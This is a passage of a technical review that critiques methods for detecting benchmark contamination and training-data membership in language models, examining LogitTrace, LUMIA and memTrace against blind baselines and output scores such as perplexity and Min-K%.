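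Liu and colleagues' sequences would make a good test of this. The positives would be sequences that the original model completed and the retrained one did not, and the negatives the 1 percent that survived the strict filter, about 1,500 sequences for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. The original model recites both groups exactly, so the worst rank is 1 for every sequence and cannot separate them. Perplexity might still differ between the groups, so a researcher could match them on it before comparing a probe with other output scores.

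*Guess or Recall?* (2025) uses internal signals to make a similar distinction between text that a model can guess from its general knowledge of language and text that it recalls from training. It trains classifiers on the model's attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on the ones before it. The output-based alternative is to check whether another model can produce the same continuation. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-2 XL, which was trained on different data and completed a larger share of the surviving sequences as the filter became stricter. If two models produce the same continuation, that suggests a guessable pattern, although both may have memorized the same famous quotation. A classifier based on internal states would have to improve on the second model's predictions to show that it detects recall.

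## LogitTrace: layer-by-layer answer digits as a sign of benchmark contamination

If a model was trained on a leaked test problem and its answer, it may recall the answer even when the problem is reworded, and a search for matching text would find nothing. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed a detector for such cases in *MemLens* and renamed it LogitTrace in a later revision. It applies the logit lens just before the model answers a math question and tracks the probabilities of the ten digits through the layers.

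### From digit probabilities to 24 channels

The researchers give the model the question followed by the word "Answer:", and read the hidden states at the last position, from which the model predicts the start of its answer. At each layer ℓ, LogitTrace keeps only the logit-lens probabilities of the digits and rescales them to add up to one. It then computes the entropy and the maximum of the rescaled values. For digit d, the rescaled probability is

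$$p_\ell(d)=\frac{P_\ell(d)}{\sum_{j=0}^{9}P_\ell(j)}$$

P_ℓ(d) is the total probability of the tokens for digit d at that layer. Suppose layer 20 gives "7" a probability of 0.06, "3" a probability of 0.04 and the other digits zero. The rescaled values are 0.6 and 0.4, with an entropy of 0.67 and a maximum of 0.6. If layer 21 gives "7" a probability of 0.16 and "3" a probability of 0.04, the rescaled values are 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy falls to 0.50 and the maximum rises to 0.8. The rescaled values don't show that all the digits together had only a tenth of the probability at layer 20.

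The ten digit probabilities, the entropy and the maximum make 12 numbers per layer. LogitTrace adds the change in each from the layer before, which makes 24 channels. In a model with 28 layers, each question becomes a table of 672 numbers.

The researchers then standardize each channel separately for each question by subtracting its mean over the layers and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the absolute level of confidence. For example, a maximum of 0.12, 0.14, 0.20 and 0.30 at four layers becomes −1.00, −0.71, 0.14 and 1.57. A maximum of 0.14, 0.18, 0.30 and 0.50 becomes the same four numbers, although it ends much higher. Other channels may preserve some of the difference.

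A small convolutional network classifies the table as contaminated or clean. Its filters each cover three neighboring layers, and three rounds of filtering let it combine information from seven layers. The network then averages the results over all layers, so its output reflects how early a digit became dominant mainly through how many layers it stayed dominant.

He and colleagues had expected a simpler signal: the model would settle on the correct digit in early layers if the question was contaminated. They found that several digits often stay active, even for clean questions, and left the network to learn the pattern. Among the questions that the detector classified correctly, one digit did tend to dominate within the first ten layers if the question was contaminated. However, when they later fine-tuned a model on clean questions, the digit that dominated early was not always the correct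 one.

An early digit may therefore not be a recalled answer. In Yan and colleagues' examples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correct answer did not show clearly until well after the first ten layers, and Qwen3-8B followed a similar pattern. The logit lens is also unreliable in early layers. The formula in *MemLens* leaves out the final normalization, so the apparent confidence depends on the length of the hidden vector. If one digit's logit is 1 above the other nine, its probability is 0.23, and doubling the vector's length raises it to 0.45.

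### Detection rates on four models

For three Qwen models, He and colleagues took the contaminated questions from MATH-500 and from the 1983 to 2024 editions of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. They kept only questions for which the model's completion exactly matched the reference answer. The clean questions came from AIME 2025, LiveMathBench and Minerva Math, a set of university science problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, they counted MATH-500 as clean. They also had GPT-4o-mini rephrase the questions, translate them into French, or make small changes to the wording ("perturbed" in the table), without changing numbers or formulas.

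The perplexity baseline flags a question if the model assigns unusually high probability to the reference answer. The completion baseline flags it if the model's greedy completion matches the reference answer. Output similarity compares the greedy answer with several random samples, since a memorized answer should vary little. The table shows each detector's detection rate minus its false-positive rate, in percentage points, so 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

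| Wording and model | LogitTrace | Perplexity | Output similarity | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Qwen2.5-7B | 90.0 | 86.5 | 36.7 | 88.4 |
| Original, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.8 | 92.3 | 52.0 | 91.3 |
| Original, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.5 | 42.0 | 85.6 |
| Original, Qwen3-8B | 72.7 | 30.3 | 45.0 | 85.8 |
| Rephrased, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9 | 28.8 | 17.3 | 13.0 |
| Rephrased, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.6 | 34.7 | 29.6 | 14.6 |
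| Rephrased, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 | 25.5 | 23.4 | −2.0 |
| Rephrased, Qwen3-8B | 80.0 | 21.4 | 50.5 | 16.8 |
| Translated, Qwen2.5-7B | 18.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| Translated, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| Translated, Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 | 22.8 | 19.1 | −0.2 |
| Translated, Qwen3-8B | 68.0 | 19.6 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| Perturbed, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6 | 19.0 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Perturbed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.8 | 23.7 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
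| Perturbed, Llama-3.1-8B | 56.5 | 16.8 | 28.0 | −1.9 |
| Perturbed, Qwen3-8B | 50.5 | 20.8 | 31.5 | 16.9 |

On questions in their original wording, LogitTrace clearly beats perplexity only for Qwen3-8B, where the perplexity threshold flagged 39.7 percent of the clean questions. LogitTrace is slightly ahead for Qwen2.5-7B, level for Llama and 8.5 points behind for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The completion baseline automatically scores high because the researchers used its criterion to choose the contaminated questions.

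The main evidence for LogitTrace comes from reworded questions, where it beats perplexity by 19 to 59 points on rephrased text, 8 to 48 on translations and 26 to 40 on perturbed text. Part of this lead may come from the choice of threshold. For Qwen2.5-7B, rephrasing reduced perplexity's detection rate from 87.6 to 29.2 percent and its false-positive rate from 1.1 to 0.4 percent, which suggests that the threshold had become too strict. On perturbed questions, perplexity flagged 19.0 percent of the contaminated ones and none of the clean ones, so a looser threshold would probably have done better. Comparing AUCs would avoid this problem because they don't depend on a single threshold.

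The comparison in the table also covers only one of the two cases of paraphrased contamination, the one in which the test question is reworded. In the other, the training data contain a paraphrase and the test has the original. He and colleagues cite an experiment of this second kind, in which training on reworded questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, raised Llama 2's accuracy from around 50 percent to nearly 89.

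### Old tests against other tests

There is good independent evidence that older math questions leaked into Qwen's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 percent of each question and checked whether they wrote the rest exactly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6 percent of MATH-500 questions, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model did so for any LiveMathBench question.

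However, with 80 percent of the question in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, and Llama completed three. Competition problems often end in stock phrases such as "Find m + n", which a model can guess. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2026) found that models guess a significant share of the texts they complete exactly. LogitTrace's contaminated group may therefore include questions that the model never saw.

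Some of the clean labels are also doubtful. He and colleagues describe their clean tests as newer than the models, but *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) had already published all 272 Minerva Math problems, which came from public MIT course materials. MATH-500 is a doubtful clean set for Llama as well, since its questions come from a collection published in 2021. When given 80 percent of each question, Llama completed 17.8 percent of MATH-500, compared with 5.0 percent of LiveMathBench. Questions wrongly labeled clean would tend to make a good detector look worse, so they probably don't explain LogitTrace's success. In the revised version, He and colleagues acknowledge that the true training data are unavailable and call the detector's verdicts diagnostic evidence, not proof.

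A difference in source could explain much more of it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Minerva Math covers subjects such as solid-state chemistry and special relativity, and 81 of its 272 problems have symbolic answers, which may not begin with a digit. LogitTrace's network receives a separate channel for each digit, so it could learn which first digits are typical of each test, or what a model's digit probabilities look like when the answer is a formula.

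The low false-positive rates don't rule this out. The three clean tests for Qwen contain 402 questions, only 30 of them from AIME 2025. If He and colleagues used all 402, the false-positive rate of 5.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B amounts to about 22 questions. If all 22 came from AIME 2025, the detector would be flagging nearly three quarters of the new AIME questions, which would mean it was detecting AIME questions rather than leaked ones. A separate false-positive rate for AIME 2025 would show whether this happened.

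Success on reworded questions also does not rule out that possibility, because rewording does not change the subject, numbers or formulas. A detector that recognized AIME problems by their content would be less affected by rewording than one that relied on the exact words.

A distinctive pattern across layers can also arise without memorization. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) took texts that the Pythia models supposedly had not trained on and split them into two groups by surface features. In one case, the accuracy of a probe that told the groups apart varied by 29.1 percentage points across layers. The variation was larger when the texts being compared differed more on the surface.

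### Memory or ability

The groups also differ because of how He and colleagues chose the contaminated questions. The model's completion matched the reference answer for every contaminated question but for only 9 to 14 percent of the clean ones. A detector that perfectly predicted these matches would therefore score 86 to 91 points on the original wording, even if it detected only whether the model could solve the problem.

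Braun warns that contamination probes can pick up a model's competence instead of its memory of the test, and recommends reading hidden states before the model generates any of the answer. LogitTrace does this, but it decodes those states as answer digits, so its readings still directly reflect the model's confidence in an answer. *DICE* (2024), an earlier contamination detector based on internal states, could have the same problem. Its predictions explained 61 to 75 percent of the variation in fine-tuned models' performance, which could mean that contamination raised their scores or that the detector responded to competence.

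The rephrased questions provide some evidence that LogitTrace does more than predict correct answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged 63.1 percent of the contaminated questions after rephrasing, although the model's completion matched the reference for only 16.7 percent. A better control would compare leaked and clean questions of equal difficulty. Braun suggests estimating difficulty from the share of other models that answer each question correctly, using models that predate the test or have verified clean training data.

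### The missing last-layer control

The convolutional network has about 79,000 parameters trained on labeled questions of both kinds, while each baseline compares a single score with a threshold. The comparison therefore can't separate the value of the intermediate layers from the value of training. The training procedure keeps the version of the network with the highest AUC on the 20 percent of questions set aside for validation, and the paper describes no separate test set. The reported rates are too optimistic if they include validation or training questions.

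The most useful control would be a classifier with the same training that receives only the last layer's digit probabilities, together with the perplexity of the question and of the answer. He and colleagues report no such control for final-layer confidence. Their experiment on layers removed the late ones instead. They measured the result by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged questions that are contaminated) with recall R (the share of contaminated questions that the detector flags):

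$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Layers used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 68.7 | 64.5 |
| First half | 81.4 | 75.8 |
| All | 95.2 | 88.9 |

The researchers conclude that early layers already contain strong cues. F1 makes this hard to judge, because a detector that flags every question can score well on it. If the F1 of 95.2 comes from the same questions as the detection rates, about 52 percent of the Qwen2.5-7B questions were contaminated, and flagging all of them would give an F1 of about 68. The first third of the layers scored about the same, at 68.7. The result for the first half is more convincing. Adding the second half raised F1 by 13 or 14 points, and some or all of that gain could come from the last layer alone.

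He and colleagues also compared the convolutional network with a small transformer and with a simpler network that averages each channel over the layers. Comparing it with the simpler network can't show whether the order of the layers matters, because standardization gives every channel a mean of zero across the layers of each question. If the researchers applied it as described, the simpler network received only zeros.

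### Fine-tuning on clean questions

The strongest evidence for LogitTrace comes from an experiment in which the questions stay the same and the model changes. He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on clean questions for 32 passes, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction made from two smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

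The rank r sets the size of B and A, and so the number of trainable parameters, which ranged from 20 million to 1.3 billion. The researchers set α to 2r, so the multiplier was 2 at every rank. They then ran the existing detector, without retraining it, on the fine-tuning questions.

| LoRA rank | Exact matches (%) | Flagged as contaminated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17.8 | 2.2 |
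| 8 | 27.2 | 14.9 |
| 32 | 52.2 | 29.7 |
| 128 | 69.8 | 39.9 |
| 512 | 78.5 | 45.1 |

Source, wording and difficulty can't explain this increase, because they are the same in every row. The detector must be responding to something that fine-tuning changed in the model, and its response grew with the number of exact matches. For one question that the researchers tracked, the detector's estimated probability of contamination rose from 0.20 in the original model to 0.62 at rank 16 and 0.98 at rank 256.

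The experiment has no comparison group of clean questions left out of the fine-tuning. Thirty-two passes over a small set of math problems could change how the model processes all math questions. If the share flagged among left-out questions had also risen from 2 to 30 percent, exposure to the particular questions would explain only about 15 points of the 43-point rise.

The starting rate of 2.2 percent is also lower than expected, since LogitTrace flagged 12.8 percent of Llama's clean questions in the main comparison. If the fine-tuning set happened to favor questions with clean-looking trajectories, almost any change to the model would have raised the rate. That could explain a few points of the increase, but hardly all of it.

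The experiment doesn't show an advantage over the model's outputs either. At rank 512, LogitTrace failed to flag at least a third of the questions even though they produced an exact match. The completion test would have shown a rise of 61 points, compared with 43 for LogitTrace. He and colleagues give no perplexities for these questions and did not test reworded versions, the kind of question on which LogitTrace had its large lead.

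### Applying the detector to MMLU

He and colleagues also ran the detector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the mathematics questions in MMLU. It flagged 94.9 percent of them, and the model's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest. They infer that much of the model's success on this test may come from recall. But nobody outside Qwen's developer knows which questions were in the training data, and a detector that responded to easy questions would produce the same gap in accuracy. The detector may also work badly on multiple-choice questions, which differ from those it was trained on.

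*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) uses outputs alone to separate recall from ability. It has a model answer the original questions and altered versions with the same structure, without writing out its reasoning, and compares its performance on the two sets. A model that can solve the problems should do about equally well on both, while a memorized answer helps only with the original.

An example from He and colleagues shows why such pairs are useful. Given only the words "minimum rotation degrees, regular pentagon, symmetry", a model correctly answered 72, which the researchers take as a strong sign of recall. When they changed the pentagon in the full question to a hexagon, the model correctly answered 60, and for an impossible polygon with 4.5 sides it answered 80. Each answer is 360 divided by the number of sides, so the model may have applied that rule rather than recalled the answer.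 If LogitTrace flagged the pentagon and hexagon questions equally often, it would be responding to the kind of problem. Flagging only the leaked version would be much better evidence of memorization than its results on MMLU.

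## LUMIA: linear probes on benchmarks where the text alone gives members away

He and colleagues trained LogitTrace on questions whose labels depended largely on which test they came from. Many benchmarks for membership detection have a similar problem, because their members are older than their non-members. LUMIA, a detector based on hidden states, reaches AUCs of up to 0.99 on such benchmarks. When members and non-members come from the same period, its AUCs fall to between 0.57 and 0.60 for most kinds of text, and its lead over the best output scores shrinks to a small one.

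### Benchmarks divided by date

WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia event pages, takes its members from before 2017 and its non-members from 2023 or later. These pages almost always mention a date, so Das and colleagues tested how well dates alone identify members. Their baseline, which was blind (it had no access to a model), found 52.3 percent of the members while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the non-members. At the same false-positive rate, the best published detector with access to a model found 43.2 percent, and a blind classifier that used all the words found 94.7 percent.

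In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently built a similar baseline, a random forest that combines the votes of 500 small decision trees based on word counts. On WikiMIA it reached an AUC of 0.988 with 32-token excerpts and 0.994 with 128-token excerpts. Many of the words it relied on most were years, such as "2014" and "2023".

Matching the two groups by date of writing doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Some of the same researchers had earlier built a benchmark from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, using only books first published between 1850 and 1910. The members were in the library by February 2019, and the non-members were added later. The random forest still reached an AUC of 0.997, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard notes it adds to each file. Das and colleagues found, for example, that web links that used to end in ".htm" now ended in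 ".html". When Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC fell only to 0.889. The newer additions also contained less old-fashioned spelling, such as "mediæval", and fewer racial slurs.

A research paper's citations indicate its age. One benchmark takes its members from all the papers posted to arXiv, an online archive, before March 2023 and its non-members from those posted that month. Das and colleagues labeled a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This rule found 10.6 percent of the members with no false positives, while the best detector that queried a model found 5.9 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

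Narrowing the gap to a month removes most of the difference. When Meeus and colleagues compared papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, their blind baseline reached only 0.534, and detectors with access to the model stayed close to chance. But Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4", which came out that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting term from a conference with a March deadline.

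Output scores also separate members from non-members better when the two groups differ in date. Duan and colleagues compared members from the Wikipedia part of the Pile with two sets of non-members, one from the Pile's own test set and one from articles created in August 2023 or later. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, using the newer non-members raised the AUC of perplexity from 0.516 to 0.680, and the AUC of the comparison with a reference model from 0.579 to 0.796. Both tests used the same model and the same source of members, so the model had not retained the members any better in the second test.

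### MIMIR and its filter for shared phrases

MIMIR avoids the difference in dates because its members and non-members both come from the Pile. It covers seven sources, including Wikipedia, code from GitHub and a collection of math problems called DM Mathematics. Duan and colleagues used documents of more than 100 words and cut them to at most 200.

The two groups still share many phrases. For a text of m words, Duan and colleagues measure the overlap as the share of its n-word sequences that appear somewhere in the training data:

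$$\text{overlap}_n(x)=\frac{1}{m-n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-n+1}\mathbb{1}\{x_i\dots x_{i+n-1}\ \text{occurs in the training data}\}$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. MIMIR comes in versions that discard non-members whose overlap with the training data, the Pile, exceeds a chosen limit. The mildest filter removes non-members if more than 80 percent of their 13-word sequences occur in the Pile. The strictest removes them if more than 20 percent of their seven-word sequences do. A 200-word non-member contains 194 seven-word sequences, so at most 38 of them can occur in the Pile under the strictest filter.

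Strict filtering makes the two groups different again. The average GitHub text in the Pile's test set shares 76.9 percent of its seven-word sequences with the training data, so a text that shares less than 20 percent is highly unusual code. Filtering raised the AUC of perplexity from 0.506 to 0.780 on medical papers from PubMed Central and from 0.678 to 0.878 on GitHub. Duan and colleagues warn against treating filtering as a way to improve a benchmark, because it selects the non-members least like the training data.

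Meeus and colleagues used their blind baseline to confirm the problem. Under the mildest filter, its AUC was between 0.497 and 0.525 for every source except GitHub, where it was 0.679. Under the strictest filter, it ranged from 0.539 on web pages to 0.860 on GitHub. They recommend the mildly filtered version without GitHub.

Output scores do little better than guessing on the version Meeus and colleagues recommend. They tested 11 output-based detectors on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, using 500 members and 500 non-members from each of six sources. The highest AUC was 0.539, and perplexity's AUC ranged from 0.484 to 0.525. Several of the detectors were new methods that their developers had reported as better than the older scores, often based on results from WikiMIA.

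### A classifier for every layer

Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024), in *LUMIA*, tested whether hidden states could do better on both kinds of benchmark. They run a text through the model once and average the hidden states of its n tokens at each layer ℓ:

$$A_\ell(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}h_j^{(\ell)}$$

LUMIA then trains one small classifier per layer to predict membership from this average, and reports the AUC of the best layer. It calls the classifiers linear probes but describes them as multi-layer perceptrons, which are small neural networks that can also learn non-linear patterns.

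The experiments covered the Pythia models and GPT-Neo, another family trained on the Pile. For most benchmarks, the researchers used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. They trained the probes on a random 80 percent of the texts, tested them on the rest, and averaged three runs with different samples.

Before LUMIA, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic-regression probe on a model's internal activations in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*. According to Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used a single layer and first fine-tuned the model to be sure that it had seen the members, so the fine-tuned copy served as a proxy for the original. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues object that some texts may then have been in the training data twice, and that the proxy's hidden states are not guaranteed to resemble the original's. LUMIA uses the original model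 without fine-tuning.

The predecessor's AUC on WikiMIA was 0.698, far below that of the blind baselines. It did worse still in a test by Meeus and colleagues in which neither dates nor topics could help. The test compared synthetic passages that researchers had inserted into the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with passages from the same generator that they had left out. For passages inserted 1,000 times, perplexity reached 0.592, Min-K% 0.626 and a comparison with another language model 0.704. The probe got 0.480, no better than guessing, so its ability to detect members did not carry over to this test. It may have failed because the synthetic passages were unlike the texts it had learned from, so the result doesn't rule out a useful signal in the hidden states.

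### What the 15.7 percent average includes

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues report that LUMIA improves on earlier methods by an average of 15.71 percent. This is a relative gain, not a difference in AUC points. For example, on Wikipedia texts in the mildly filtered MIMIR, perplexity has an AUC of 0.516 and LUMIA has 0.570, so the difference of 0.054 counts as a gain of 10.5 percent.

The average also gives weak competitors the same weight as strong ones. On strictly filtered math problems, LUMIA has an AUC of 0.950, Min-K% has 0.927, and the comparison with a reference model has 0.414, which is worse than guessing. The average includes both LUMIA's 2.5 percent gain over Min-K% and its 129 percent gain over the reference comparison. An investigator would use the better of those two competing methods, so only the 2.5 percent gain matters in practice.

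The comparison is also unequal because LUMIA learns from 1,600 labeled texts on most benchmarks, while the output-based detectors are not trained. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues took most of the output-based results from earlier studies, so the two kinds of detector did not score exactly the same test texts.

### LUMIA beside the blind baselines

The AUCs below come from a table of LUMIA's results on the date-divided benchmarks. The table also includes the blind baselines, listed among the earlier methods as "heuristics".

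| Benchmark | Best earlier detector that queries a model | Blind baseline | LUMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.99 |
| Gutenberg | 0.856 | 0.964 | 0.98 |
| Wikipedia, newer non-members | 0.796 | 0.799 | 0.93 |
| ArXiv, non-members from August 2020 | 0.723 | 0.756 | 0.86 |
| ArXiv, non-members from March 2023 | 0.678 | 0.684 | 0.93 |

On WikiMIA, LUMIA is ahead of the blind baseline by 0.003. The researchers used only 250 members and 250 non-members from this benchmark, so each test set had about 50 of each. These form about 2,500 member/non-member pairs, and a lead of 0.003 means LUMIA ranked about eight more pairs correctly. The random forest's score of 0.994 on the longer excerpts is slightly above LUMIA's.

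The lead of 0.016 on Gutenberg is equally weak evidence, because the random forest of Meeus and colleagues reached 0.997 there without using a language model. LUMIA also keeps only the beginning of each book's file, up to the length that the model can read at once, so the text it keeps may include the notes whose format changed. Das and colleagues found 55.1 percent of the members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent using only the first 1,000 characters of each book.

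WikiMIA and Gutenberg leave almost no room for improvement over the blind baselines, so results on them cannot show whether LUMIA detects that a text was in the training data. The ArXiv benchmark with non-members from March 2023 leaves more room, and LUMIA beats the blind baseline on it by 0.246, or by 0.207 if compared with the 0.723 that Das and colleagues report for their blind baseline.

### Two explanations for the ArXiv gap

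LUMIA's lead on ArXiv could mean that the hidden states contain traces of training. The blind baseline used only the years in the citations, and the random forest, which used all the common words, reached an AUC of just 0.690. If the text contains little more information about membership than that, a detector with an AUC of 0.93 must be getting the rest from the model's training.

Two other results are consistent with this. LUMIA usually did better on larger models, which tend to memorize more. On the date-divided benchmarks, it tended to do better on Pythia models trained on the original Pile than on those trained on a deduplicated version. The test texts are the same for both versions, so a consistent difference would have to come from the models.

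Alternatively, the probe may just be a stronger text classifier, if hidden states capture a paper's topic and period better than word counts do. A good classifier could do much better than the blind score of 0.684 on the same papers.

This explanation also fits the effect of model size, because larger models represent text in more detail. The effect is inconsistent on this benchmark, however. For Pythia, the AUC fell from 0.92 with 2.8 billion parameters to 0.84 with 12 billion when the training data had no duplicates, and to 0.86 when it did. Greater memorization in larger models would have raised the AUC. The 0.02 gap between the two 12-billion-parameter models is within the sampling error of a test with about 200 papers per class.

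Some of the member labels may also be wrong. The earlier researchers built the benchmark for OpenLLaMA, whose training data included ArXiv papers up to February 2023. Pythia and GPT-Neo were trained on the Pile, whose ArXiv papers stop in July 2020. If Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues kept the original definition of a member, some of their members date from the 31 months in between, and neither model family can have seen those papers in the Pile.

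Suppose that a fifth of the labeled members come from those months. A detector that identified every paper in the training data perfectly could do no better than chance on this fifth. Its AUC would be

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$$

which is lower than LUMIA's 0.93. A detector of old papers could exceed this limit easily. The papers from those months would in fact make a good test, because a probe that detects training should treat them like the papers from March 2023, whereas one that detects age should place many of them with the members. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues report no such breakdown.

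The best evidence for choosing between the explanations comes from Wikipedia and ArXiv texts in the Pile, which LUMIA tested against non-members from two periods. With later non-members, LUMIA leads the best output score by 0.134 on Wikipedia and 0.137 on ArXiv. Most of this lead disappears when the non-members come from the Pile's own test set, which removes the difference in dates. Under the mildest filter, LUMIA then trails by 0.008 on Wikipedia and leads by 0.022 on ArXiv. Traces of training should be present in both comparisons, because the members always come from the Pile's training set.

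Low overlap between unseen text and the training data isn't enough to restore LUMIA's large lead. Later Wikipedia articles are cleaner examples of unseen text than articles from the Pile's test set, because they share only about 14 percent of their seven-word sequences with the training data, compared with over 30 percent for the test-set articles. That difference could in principle explain the drop, but the strictest version of MIMIR has similarly low overlap, and there LUMIA's AUC on Wikipedia is 0.690, only 0.013 above the best output score.

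The best layers also differ between the benchmarks. In Pythia, performance on the date-divided sets peaked from around layers 3 to 5, whereas on MIMIR it peaked around layer 10 and again between layers 15 and 18. Other probes of recited text depended most on genre and wording in the early layers, so a classifier that uses the wording should peak early. GPT-Neo doesn't fit this pattern, since its deeper layers were better on both kinds of benchmark.

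### What remains on MIMIR

The next table compares the detectors on MIMIR, using the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on deduplicated data. "Best output" is the highest AUC among perplexity, the zlib ratio, Min-K% and the reference comparison. The blind scores come from Meeus and colleagues, who give none for the strictly filtered version of Hacker News, a discussion site.

| Source | Mild filter: blind | Best output | LUMIA | Strict filter: blind | Best output | LUMIA |
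|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.578 | 0.570 | 0.580 | 0.677 | 0.690 |
| Web pages | 0.525 | 0.582 | 0.600 | 0.539 | 0.644 | 0.660 |
| PubMed Central | 0.508 | 0.559 | 0.580 | 0.783 | 0.792 | 0.980 |
| ArXiv | 0.501 | 0.555 | 0.577 | 0.730 | 0.787 | 0.800 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.499 | 0.514 | 0.600 | 0.799 | 0.927 | 0.950 |
| Hacker News | 0.497 | 0.549 | 0.584 | – | 0.604 | 0.690 |
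| GitHub | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.770 | 0.860 | 0.908 | 0.930 |

Under the mildest filter, LUMIA's average relative gain for this model is 13.1 percent when it is compared with each output score separately. The average gain over the best output score for each source is about 6 percent, or 0.036 in AUC. This AUC gain is largest on DM Mathematics and GitHub, at 0.086 and 0.080, and averages 0.018 over the other five sources.

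GitHub and DM Mathematics also have by far the highest overlap with the training data, more than 70 percent on average, so even the mildest filter may leave an unusual selection of non-members. The blind baseline detects this on GitHub but not on DM Mathematics. However, it counts only common words, so it could miss differences in the numbers and structure of math problems.

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues also tested an intermediate filter, which allows up to 20 percent of 13-word sequences to overlap. LUMIA tied with the best output score on Wikipedia, trailed it by 0.003 on PubMed Central and led by 0.008 on web pages. Its largest leads were again on GitHub (0.080) and DM Mathematics (0.073).

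Hidden states did somewhat better on GPT-Neo. On the 2.7-billion-parameter version with the mildest filter, LUMIA's AUC was about 0.04 to 0.07 higher than the best output score's on every source, but it was still below 0.60 on all of them except GitHub.

Strict filtering produces much higher scores, including 0.980 on PubMed Central, where the best output-based score is 0.792. But the blind baseline reaches 0.783 on the same selection, so the texts differ considerably. On DM Mathematics, LUMIA has an AUC of 1.000 even with the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million parameters, but only 0.550 with that model under the mildest filter. A model that small is unlikely to have memorized nearly every math problem in the sample, and if it had, the score under the mildest filter would be higher. The probe has almost certainly learned which math problems survive the filter.

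### Choosing the best of 36 layers

The remaining gains are small enough for the choice of layer to matter. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues describe only an 80/20 split into training and validation texts, with no separate texts for choosing the layer. They therefore seem to have picked the best layer and measured its AUC on the same texts.

On MIMIR, the 20 percent amounts to 400 texts, half of them members. An AUC near 0.55 then has a standard error of about 0.029 in a single run, and about 0.017 when averaged over three runs with separate test texts. Picking the best of the 36 layers in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model inflates the score on average by at most about 2.1 standard errors, the figure for layers with independent errors:

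$$2.1 \times 0.017 \approx 0.036 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 2.1 \times 0.029 \approx 0.061$$

The smaller figure applies if the researchers averaged the runs before choosing the layer, and the larger applies if they chose a layer in each run and then averaged. They don't say which they did.

Selection also inflates the best output score, which is the highest of four. The effect is smaller because there are fewer scores to choose from and Duan and colleagues calculated them on up to 2,000 texts per source.

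Choosing the layer this way can't explain all of LUMIA's performance. Even without GitHub, its AUCs under the mildest filter are 0.07 to 0.10 above chance, more than layer selection would produce, so the probe probably detects some real difference between the groups. But layer selection could explain LUMIA's lead over the best output score. That lead averages 0.036, which is no larger than the inflation that selection would produce if the layers were independent, and it averages only 0.018 outside GitHub and DM Mathematics. A classifier trained on all four output scores might close any remaining gap.

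## memTrace: high scores where perplexity is at chance

On MIMIR with the mildest filter, LUMIA beat the best output score by only 0.036 on average. A later detector, memTrace, leads by more than 0.3 on the Wikipedia texts in the same version of the benchmark, for six of the seven models tested. In *Neural Breadcrumbs*, Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) take this as evidence that earlier detectors failed because they used only a model's outputs. They argue that a model processes training texts differently from new ones, and that this difference can be visible inside the network even when it barely shows in the output probabilities.

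memTrace's scores were the same in the first version of the study, which Makhija and colleagues released in September 2025. For the version they presented in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, they added two more output scores to the comparison and explained why each kind of feature should respond to memorization.

### From one pass to 2,085 features

memTrace runs the model once over a text and condenses its hidden states, attention weights and next-token probabilities into a fixed list of statistics. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, which has 16 layers, the list has 2,085 entries.

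Of these, 431 describe how much each token's hidden state changes from one layer to the next. memTrace measures the distance between the two vectors and the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s_t^{(\ell)}=\big\lVert h_t^{(\ell+1)}-h_t^{(\ell)}\big\rVert_2,\qquad c_t^{(\ell)}=\cos\big(h_t^{(\ell+1)},\,h_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

If a hidden state changes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the distance is 1.41 and the cosine is 0.96. If it changes from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the distance is 5 but the cosine is 1, because the vector has become longer without changing direction. For each pair of layers, memTrace records the mean, spread and extremes of these measures over the whole text, and the positions where the extremes occur. Makhija and colleagues expect smaller changes in memorized text, because a network can learn a shortcut to a continuation that appeared often in its training data.

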